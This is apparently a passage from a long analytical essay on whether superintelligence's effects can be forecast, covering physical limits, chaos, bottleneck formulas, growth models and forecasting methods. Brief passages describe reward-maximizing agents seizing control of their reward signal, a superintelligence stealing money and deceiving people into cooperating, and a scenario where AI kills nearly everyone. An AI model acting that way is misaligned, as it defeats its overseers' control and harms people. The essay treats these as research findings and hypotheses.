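He also pointed to problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. In one of them, called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ parts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine could check the parts one by one. Mathematicians have proved that no method lets an ordinary computer quickly work out the output of every such circuit.

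Many other supposed limits on computing are only conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, holds that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. A suspected limit can also turn out to be real. Aaronson said that experts had gone through and understood an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum computers. A forecast about superintelligence is therefore much safer when it relies on a theorem than on what most experts believe.

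### Would an alien mind think in familiar ways?

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky extended the argument from machines to minds in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that people could probably talk to intelligent aliens, because everyone who solves problems has limited space, time and materials. To use these well, a mind needs to represent objects, causes and goals, break hard problems into easier ones, and remember what worked before. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) makes the related argument that an agent with finite memory, computing power and bandwidth cannot hold a perfect copy of the world, so it has to use a simplified model.

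Minsky's other argument was that simple ideas have few close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had listed the simplest possible computer programs and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped at once, many erased their data, and most of the rest got stuck in loops. Every program that did anything interesting counted by adding one symbol at a time to a string. He concluded that any mind searching through simple processes would soon discover arithmetic.

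A superintelligence would find the same arithmetic that humans have, because nobody can change it slightly. Someone who leaves out the number 4, for example, needs a new answer to 2 + 2. If they choose 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Making the rest of arithmetic consistent with that choice only gives the old numbers new names.

This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to share the simplest human ideas, and a system trained on human writing would learn them anyway. But Minsky's search also suggests that the resemblance might not extend to more complicated ideas. There are more complicated ways of counting, which he thought a mind would find only much later, and a superintelligence could search much further than people have. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and granted that they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, while it is still concerned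 with survival and control of the physical world. He hoped that even far more advanced aliens would keep track of space and time, and that people could at least discuss those with them.

### Sixteen bounces

Physics also limits how far ahead anyone can predict. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knew the present state of the universe and could calculate its entire future. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* responds to Laplace with chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small errors in what an observer knows about it grow exponentially. Predictions about such a system fail after a time, even if the observer knows the laws perfectly.

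Pinball shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a ball bounces among round bumpers with a radius of 2 centimetres, spaced 10 centimetres apart. If the ball hits a bumper slightly off the predicted spot, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next bumper its error is about ten times as large. An observer who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would be off by 10⁻⁹ metres after one bounce. After nine bounces the error would be 10 centimetres, the distance between bumpers, and the observer could no longer predict which bumper the ball would hit next.

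Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only three bounces. Quantum mechanics limits precision to around 10⁻¹⁷ metres for a steel ball of ordinary weight, so no observer, however intelligent, could predict more than about sixteen bounces ahead.

Weather is also chaotic, and Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of it become useless after about ten days, when they predict worse than historical averages do. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements. He adds that a limit on prediction is no evidence that humans are close to it. A superintelligence might also find large-scale patterns that people have missed. People already use such patterns when they predict that London will be warmer in July than in January without knowing which days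 will be wet.

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that an agent does not need to predict everything it can control. Good pinball players keep the ball where their flippers can reach it. People build roofs even though they cannot forecast next month's storms. A person can balance a broom on one hand without being able to predict its fall a minute in advance, because they only need to predict its motion a fraction of a second ahead and keep correcting.

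Another reader pointed out that chaos can make a system easier to steer, since a small push has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA engineers took a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind and sent it on to a comet. They needed very little fuel, because small changes at the right moments greatly altered its path.

Steering a system usually requires continued contact, because the system soon drifts off course without its controller. Other agents can also resist being steered. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. One reader objected that ordinary manipulators manage well enough without precise predictions. This seems right, at least for manipulation that needs only a rough result and can continue for months.

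Chaos therefore lets us confidently forecast some things a superintelligence could not know, though we can infer little from this about what it could achieve. For example, it could not say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, unless it planned to control the weather.

### Knowing what engineers could build

Known physical laws can establish lower bounds on what is possible as well as upper limits. Drexler uses the term exploratory engineering for working out from these laws what future tools could make, without predicting who will make it or when. A sound design gives a lower bound because better designs may exist.

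Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), explains why engineers can do this although scientists cannot foresee their own discoveries. An engineer needs only to show that something will work well enough. The designer of a suspension bridge must be sure that the load on a cable is less than the load that would break it, but does not have to know either load exactly. Before the Voyager spacecraft reached Saturn, scientists correctly predicted how sharp its photographs of the rings would be, but they could not predict what the photographs would show.

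Spaceflight is the classic success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how fast a rocket can go:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, counting losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres a second. The full rocket therefore has to weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much as the empty one. This is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. Gunpowder exhaust reaches only about 1 kilometre a second, which raises the ratio to about 12,000. Forty-one years before a rocket first reached space, Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could take people there and gunpowder could not.

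Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) lists this among the method's successes, along with Arthur C. Clarke's plan, about 19 years early, for three satellites that would relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, add the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that people should be able to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a full list of attempts might look much worse.

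Drexler's main project shows how hard it can be to tell whether a design is sound. He argued that molecular factories must be possible because living cells already contain molecular machines, which engineers could combine in new ways. He expected such technology to spread across the world within ten to fifty years, but after forty years it has not. The foundation Open Philanthropy looked into the idea and found little consensus about whether it is feasible at all.

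Drexler warned that the laws of nature determine only where technological progress ends, and that its path and pace remain unpredictable. Hanson thinks Drexler forgot this warning when he wrote as if the change would come suddenly. In Hanson's view, the same physics is just as compatible with several more centuries of steady progress.

A sound design, though, sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If they could build a molecular factory within a few years, so could a billion much smarter AIs, though they might not want to.

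Muehlhauser and Hibbard suggest applying the same method to minds. Researchers can define an ideal agent mathematically and prove how it would behave, even if nobody can build it yet. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau did this in 2011 for several kinds of agent that try to maximize a reward signal. They showed that such agents would take control of the signal itself, much as rats in an experiment kept pressing a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains. The result holds only for the kinds of agent they studied, so a forecaster would still have to know whether a real superintelligence was one of those kinds.

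### How much room the limits leave

Some physical limits leave little room for improvement. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, compares the energy that industries use to make materials with the minimum that thermodynamics allows. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. A superintelligence could therefore cut the energy needed to make a tonne of aluminium from its ore by at most about half.

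The limits on total output are much looser. Humans use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, more than 9,000 times as much. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land could supply about 6,000 terawatts, more than 300 times present use.

Physics also sets few limits on how soon this could happen. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Its panels are thin plastic film that rolls out across the ground and lasts only a year. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy for another panel, which limits how fast a supply built from such panels can grow. He applied this reasoning to a whole system that includes batteries, transmission lines 1,000 kilometres long and the factories that make everything. The energy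 it needs would allow it to double about every 16 days.

Growing from 18 terawatts to 6,000 takes a little more than eight doublings, or under five months at that rate. Binder does not predict such growth, and other industries might well slow it. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, for example, would run out at around 100 terawatts with his design, though seawater contains much more iodine and other panels might not need caesium. But a forecaster who used only the energy limits could not rule out growth this fast.

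A limit this high allows nearly every future that people argue about. The average American uses energy at a rate of nearly 10 kilowatts. Supplying that much to everyone alive would take about 80 terawatts, and 6,000 terawatts is about 75 times that. Machines could also use all of it and leave people with nothing. Hanson points out that the known limits are also consistent with a long future in which technology improves slowly and most people live at subsistence level.

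Heat is probably the most useful of these limits for planners. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose it only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount.

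Suppose a superintelligence ran fusion plants that released another 6,000 terawatts, adding 5% to the heat the Earth radiates to space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would have to warm by about 1.2%. Its average temperature seen from space is 255 K, so it would warm by about 3°C. Melting ice and other feedbacks would add to that. The same amount of solar power would add much less heat, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

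This forecast about a world with superintelligence could help people choose what to do. They could, for example, try to agree on limits to waste heat before anyone built such plants. The forecast therefore counts against the strong claim. It is conditional, since a superintelligence might put its plants in space or reflect some sunlight away from the Earth.

### Laws that nobody has discovered

All these calculations assume that the known laws are right. Physicists cannot yet combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and they do not know what most of the matter in the universe is made of, so future discoveries will change some theories. But a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever people have tested it. Drexler notes that engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's theory of gravity, although Einstein's has replaced it, because the difference is too small to matter.

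Forecasters are more likely to be misled by a correct law combined with a false assumption. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the conservation of energy to estimate the age of the sun. He thought it had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have lasted longer. The sun is actually about 4.6 billion years old. Energy is conserved in the sun, but Kelvin didn't know about nuclear fusion, although he had allowed for the possibility of unknown sources. Sanders's list of energy sources is much better founded than Kelvin's, but forecasts based on it also depend on the list being complete.

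*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about computer security. An advanced AI probably could not break a true mathematical limit, but it might find a way to make the assumptions behind the limit false. For example, nobody can break a cipher if its key is random, is as long as the message, and is used only once. But American codebreakers read some secret Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had used some keys twice.

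### Unfamiliar inventions under familiar laws

Even a complete list of physical laws would not be enough to predict what will be invented. Suppose an engineer in 1800 had learned that energy is conserved and that nothing travels faster than light. Every later invention has obeyed both laws, but knowing them would not have led the engineer to predict the telephone or the contraceptive pill.

Some inventions surprised people because they relied on laws that nobody knew. Drexler says radios and electric lights would have baffled the people of Leonardo da Vinci's time, who knew almost nothing about electricity. Leonardo understood levers and geometry well enough to design ball bearings about three centuries before anyone used them, but his flying machines could never have worked because nobody then had a science of aerodynamics. Drexler thinks people today are in a much better position than Leonardo,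 because they seem to know the laws that govern ordinary matter well.

That should prevent many surprises like radio, but people have also missed inventions whose principles they already knew. In the third century BC, Archimedes explained why things float, and the same principle applies in air, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. Drexler concedes that Leonardo understood gears well but did not foresee mechanical computers. Physicists had the laws of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s but took about half a century to propose quantum computers.

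How often this happens probably depends on the field. Sanders may well be right that people have already thought of most ways to generate and move energy, because few physical processes supply large amounts of it. Far more remains to be discovered in chemistry and biology, judging by the number of possible proteins. A forecaster can be sure that a new drug will obey the laws of chemistry without knowing what it will do to a patient.

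The social effects are even harder to predict. Nielsen, who argued firmly for physical and mathematical limits, was not sure anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would change. Clarke calculated that three satellites could reach almost everyone on Earth, but he could not have worked out from their orbits who would own them or what people would watch.

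## Do economic bottlenecks make the effects predictable?

Clarke's satellites were physically possible, but they also needed rockets, money and governments willing to let them broadcast. A superintelligence would face similar obstacles if it had to buy materials, wait for experiments and persuade people to cooperate. Some of these obstacles might be bottlenecks, steps that limit the whole process because more intelligence does not speed them up. A forecaster who could identify the bottlenecks might predict the pace of change without knowing what a superintelligence was thinking.

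### A surge or a singularity

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, the philosopher Max More was sure that AI would reach human level but doubted that the world would then change within days or weeks. He argued that a human-like mind running at enormous speed would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. Even a true superintelligence would need a lot of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than ever before but no sudden break.

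As More pointed out, businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. Similarly, American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

In both cases, the slow step was people changing how they worked. A superintelligence might not have to wait for that if it could start new companies and staff them with copies of itself. More wrote that physical changes would also take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. But those technologies might arrive soon afterwards if a superintelligence was good at designing them.

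The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a mathematical version of More's point. He wrote that adding a term for resistance to an equation removes any singularity, and that the real world always has some resistance. If an economy takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, it becomes infinite after 20 years. If no doubling can take less than a year, it never becomes infinite, but it still ends up growing about a thousandfold every decade. Benford's point therefore rules out very little of what people fear or hope for.

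### The engineer who makes itself smarter

Hanson questioned the idea that intelligence would improve itself at an accelerating rate. He thought many people imagined an engineer repeatedly making itself 1% smarter, with each improvement as hard as the last. If the first improvement takes 100 days and each one makes the engineer 1% faster, the engineer would make infinitely many improvements in 10,100 days, or about 28 years.

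Now suppose each improvement is 2% harder than the last, but the engineer gets only 1% faster each time. Each step then takes longer than the one before, so this small change in the assumption makes progress slow forever instead of exploding.

Hanson thought the second case was more realistic, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers far more productive, yet chips had kept improving at about the same rate, because designing them had become harder. Later research supports this. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But Bloom's figures are about people, and a superintelligence might fare differently because it could add copies of itself much faster than universities can train engineers.

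Hanson also doubted that faster thinking would lead to permanently faster growth. He thought a one-off cut in the cost of calculation would cause a one-off jump in world output. On the mailing list, Finney suggested that once computers did most of the thinking, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow with its total computing power. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years or so, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

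An economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. The world economy now takes more than 20 years to double. Hanson was arguing for the cautious side, but even the growth rate he was willing to concede would be far faster than any in economic history.

### What else a project needs

Economists ask how much a business gains from one more unit of an input such as labour or land. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would run short of.

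Amodei names five things that could limit what a superintelligence achieves. Cells grow and machines run only so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic or too complicated to untangle. People impose laws and have habits that are slow to change. Finally, the laws of physics set limits.

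He expects most of these limits to be temporary. The geniuses could invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or build a bigger particle accelerator. He therefore expects other factors to hold the geniuses back severely at first, and less as they find ways around these limits.

Amodei, who used to be a biologist, applies this to his old field. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more intelligence would produce many more of these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several and because many came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times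 as often, and so deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are compatible, even though the second implies progress at least as fast on average, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. Suppose curing a disease takes six rounds of experiments, each lasting eight months and depending on the one before. The cure then takes four years, however many geniuses are working on it. But they could work on a thousand diseases at once, so they might have a thousand cures after four years despite having none after the first.

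This is a testable, numerical forecast about a world with AI far more capable than today's. Its weak point is that nobody knows how many rounds of experiments a given disease will require. Amodei thinks scientists have to repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times, but that number depends partly on how good each guess is, so a better biologist might need two rounds where others need six.

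### The bottleneck formula

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument in 1967 that gives the simplest calculation of how a bottleneck limits progress. If *p* is the share of the work that becomes faster, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent on work that AI can do 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 days, but the other ten don't change, so the project now takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take ten days.

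| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The formula is attractive to forecasters because, beyond a certain point, the AI's ability hardly affects the result. If AI speeds up 90% of the work in a 100-day project, the project takes about 11 days with an AI that is 100 times faster and 10 days with one that is infinitely fast. A forecaster could therefore set a minimum of 10 days without understanding the superintelligence.

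But the limit depends on how much of the work can't be sped up. If that part is 10% of the work, the maximum speedup is tenfold, and if it is 0.1%, the maximum is 1,000-fold. Two forecasters could agree about 90% of the work and still predict limits that differ a hundredfold because they disagree about the last tenth.

The fixed part also has to stay fixed, but people have often shortened steps that looked unavoidable. In the Second World War, American shipyards at first took about 230 days to build a Liberty ship, a type of cargo vessel. They cut the average to about 42 days, and assembled one ship for launch in under five. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind's program AlphaFold can predict most shapes without an experiment, but it had to learn from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already determined over about half a century.

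The steps someone lists as bottlenecks are those they cannot see a way around, but a superintelligence might find one. This is a mild form of the animal comparison. The further a superintelligence is ahead of the person estimating *p*, the less certain the limits in the table become.

### Where the growth models part

The formula treats a project as a fixed series of steps, but in a whole economy, people can often use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. A farmer with little land can use more fertilizer, for example, though nothing can make up for having no water. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another.

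Suppose an economy needs only thinking, *T*, and physical work, *P*, in equal proportions, and both start at 1. Economists often write its output as

output = (½*T*^r + ½*P*^r)^(1/r)

where r is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *T* × *P*. Now let AI multiply the amount of thinking while physical work stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with 10,000 times the thinking |
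|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If thinking replaces physical work poorly, output can never more than double, but if it replaces it well, output has no limit. In the first case, the row is the same as the bottleneck formula with *p* at 50%. An economist who expects modest gains and one who expects an explosion could therefore use the same equation and disagree only about the number that measures how well thinking replaces physical work.

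Farming shows how a bottleneck can form in a growing economy. American farmers produce far more per person than they did in 1900, but people can eat only so much, so farming has shrunk to about 1% of the economy. Even a tenfold increase in farm productivity would now add little to total output. If AI made thinking very cheap, its share of spending might shrink in the same way, and growth would depend on whatever remained slow and expensive.

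Models that predict explosive growth add two assumptions. The first is that machines can replace people in every kind of work that matters, including physical work. Today, a country that doubles its factories without doubling its workers gets less than twice the output. If factories could also build robots to do the workers' jobs, doubling the factories and robots would double the output, and the owners could reinvest that output in more of both.

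The other assumption is that more workers produce more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that this had driven growth for most of human history. More people had more ideas, better ideas led to more food, and more food fed more people. He found that the population had grown faster as it became larger until the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore this feedback, because a richer economy could buy more AI workers. Growth would then keep speeding up unless finding new ideas became harder fast enough to prevent this, as in Hanson's second case.

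Economists often call growth explosive if it exceeds 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American output over ten years. He calculated that AI would take over or assist about 4.6% of all tasks and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the gain in output to around 1%.

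Acemoglu was estimating the effects of the AI he expected in the following decade, which he assumed would affect only 4.6% of tasks. That figure could not apply to a superintelligence, which would by definition be better than people at nearly all intellectual work, but his method could. If AI affected 60% of tasks and cut their cost by 80%, the same multiplication would give a productivity gain of 48%, although the method is meant for small changes and becomes unreliable with large ones. Forecasts range from 1% to explosive growth partly because they assume different kinds of AI.

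### How fast could machines build machines?

If robots could do all the work of making more robots and factories, the economy's growth would depend mainly on how long a set of machines took to produce its own replacement value. Economists can estimate this with a simple relation:

growth rate = share reinvested × (yearly output / value of capital) − yearly wear

Rich countries have capital (buildings, machines and roads) worth roughly three times what they produce in a year, and the world reinvests about a quarter of its output. If about 5% of capital wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or about 3%, close to the present rate.

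A fully automated economy could reinvest more of its output, because none would go to wages that workers then spend. If it reinvested half its output, it would grow by about 12% a year and double in six years. It might also need less capital for each unit of output, because its machines could run day and night and it would not have to build a house or a school for every new worker. If its capital were worth only one year's output, the same rate of reinvestment would make it grow by about 45% a year and double in a little under two years.

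Hanson forecast faster growth based on history. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years once industry had spread. The jump to farming made growth well over 200 times faster, and the jump to industry made it about 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. But two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and they don't explain why AI would cause one.

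Binder's solar design could double every 16 days if the energy needed to build it were the only limit. Duckweed, a small floating plant, already reproduces faster than that, and can double its mass in about two days from sunlight, water and minerals.

Real factories need more than energy. The most advanced chips come from plants that take years to build and use machines that only one company can make. If every robot needed such a chip, the robot population could grow no faster than the chip supply until somebody found a quicker way to make the chips or designed robots that could use simpler ones. These estimates therefore range from about two weeks to six years, and all assume that the robots exist and that their owners want to build as many as possible.

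### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists are already using AI for much of their thinking, so we can check whether their work piles up at the slow steps. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Someone who fits 45 hours of work into 38 could do about 18% more in the same 45 hours, if every part of the job sped up in proportion.

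Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but somebody has to build a newly designed protein and test it in a living system.

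Robots may eventually take over such tests. James Zou, who works on automated research at Stanford, told Hall that robots could so far do little beyond some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals was much harder. The scientists in the survey came from online panels, so too many of them may have been heavy users of AI. The survey also measured their impressions rather than the number of discoveries.

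The backlog would probably not have surprised Hanson. In 1998, Finney predicted that laboratories would one day produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them, and Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. If he was right, a growing backlog is weak evidence that progress is about to speed up or slow down much.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found the same imbalance in about 207,000 research sessions. Relative to the time tasks take, researchers used Claude two to four times as often for the fifth of tasks best suited to AI. They hardly used it for the fifth least suited, which included most physical work. The company's economists calculated that AI with current abilities might roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did everything except the physical steps, output would rise at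 most 15- or 16-fold. Under the bottleneck formula, a limit of 16 means about 6% of the work remains. Laboratory work keeps the gains in biology and chemistry lower.

Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. They are examples of how the formula might be used, but the higher figure depends on a limit that would disappear if an AI could also run laboratories.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists with a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. They may be right, but people who sign up for a ChatGPT research plan are likely to be optimists, and finishing papers sooner isn't the same as discovering more.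 Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate the coming wave of ideas from AI as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Is AI speeding up AI?

AI research might escape some of these limits, because much of it takes place inside computers. If it did, the self-improving engineer would become a real possibility. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organization.

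About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, but that percentage is a poor measure of coding speed. If those changes took as long as before and the other 12% took no time, coding would be only 14% faster. But someone who only has to give directions may finish a change in a tenth of the time.

The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

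Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its usual pace, as chipmakers needed more and more engineers. AI could then contribute a great deal to every new model without speeding up progress. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or the executive may have been less precise in an interview than the safety report was. Outsiders cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is right. Forecasters most want to know whether AI's help is growing faster than the difficulty of the work, and even the people closest to the work have described this differently.

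Total economic output would not be enough to tell which kind of growth model is right either. Explosive growth could not begin until machines could do nearly all the work that an economy depends on, so output might grow slowly right up to that point, whichever kind of model was right.

### Does a range from 1% to an explosion count as a prediction?

Growth forecasts seem about as useful as a weather forecast of somewhere between −20°C and 40°C if one economist can expect 1% growth in a decade and another can expect the economy to double every year. People mostly want a forecast to tell them which of those futures is more likely.

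The shared framework works better for conditional questions. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, the whole job can't get more than ten times faster. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, growth should be far faster than it has ever been. These statements rule out some futures that people have seriously proposed, such as one in which AI is confined to computers and physical work stays as slow as it is now, yet factories cover the planet within a year.

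Economists can also predict that value will move towards whatever remains scarce. If intelligence becomes almost free, its owners may earn less from it than the owners of land, power stations, laboratories and permits earn from theirs. Music is a small precedent. Listening to a recorded song now costs almost nothing, but people pay large sums to hear a famous singer in person. The scientists with growing backlogs fit this pattern, and Amodei had described the cause two years before the survey.

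These predictions assume that a superintelligence would pay for what it needs. Amodei includes laws and other human constraints among his limits, but he notes that they would bind only an AI that did not want to break laws or harm people. More's superintelligence also needs money and cooperation, but one willing to do either might steal the money and deceive people into cooperating. It might also ignore the bureaucracy and regulation that Amodei says partly explain why clinical trials are slow. But he attributes much of the delay to the huge studies needed to evaluate drugs that barely work, and even a lawless system would need those results to know whether such a drug worked. The length of some bottlenecks therefore depends on what the superintelligence wants, and economists cannot tell forecasters what that will be.

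The framework also becomes more informative as superintelligence gets closer, because the most important unknown is how well machines can replace the last scarce inputs, and people will learn that mostly from seeing machines used for that work. Forecasters in 2026 can measure how much laboratory work robots do today, but not how much a superintelligence's robots would do. By the time they can measure that, their forecasts may give little advance warning.

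Even an accurate forecast of growth could miss the most important effects. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly a quarter of 1% of American output during the project. An economist in 1942 could have perfectly forecast the next three years of American output without foreseeing that a single bomb would soon be able to destroy a city. Bottlenecks limit how quickly a superintelligence could rebuild the whole economy, but it might need only a small part of the economy to do something decisive.

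## How have forecasters treated the problem, and how accurate have they been?

An economist can work out what would follow if machines could do nearly all work, but a forecaster also has to estimate how likely that is. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the results of so large a change, but others have published probabilities, scenarios and surveys. Most of these forecasts stop at about the time superintelligence arrives, or cover only one aspect of what comes after.

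### Multiplying ten steps

Sanders took his argument about physics and chess from a longer paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which he and Ari Allyn-Feuer entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they took to be $25 an hour. They listed ten events that would all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

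| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
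| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten numbers gives 0.4%. Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps almost always gives a low answer; even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, and name two ways their method could mislead. AI might reach the same result by a route that skips one of the steps. Or they might have based a probability on the world as it is today, rather than on one where the earlier steps had already happened. They think they avoided both mistakes. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster once cheap and capable AI exists.

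It is unclear whether the paper went far enough. If AI could learn faster than people and run for less than $25 an hour, progress would already have beaten the paper's forecasts several times, which would be a reason to raise the odds for robots and chips as well. If each of the first five steps had an 80% chance and the other five stayed the same, the combined probability would be 12%, about thirty times the paper's estimate. The contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

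The paper relies on constraints, not on the animal comparison. Its lowest probability rests partly on the physics of transistors, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect will keep chips from becoming efficient enough in time. But the paper covers very little of what a superintelligence would do. A superintelligence that cost $1,000 an hour would not count, however clever it was. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set aside the possibility of a superintelligence killing everyone with a virus or tiny robots, because the price of the AI hardly matters for something that has to happen only once. Their estimate could therefore be right even if a superintelligence had already changed the world beyond recognition.

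### Writing out one future

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a single course of events with two possible endings. In it, an American company automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the race with China continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control, but very few of them hold power.

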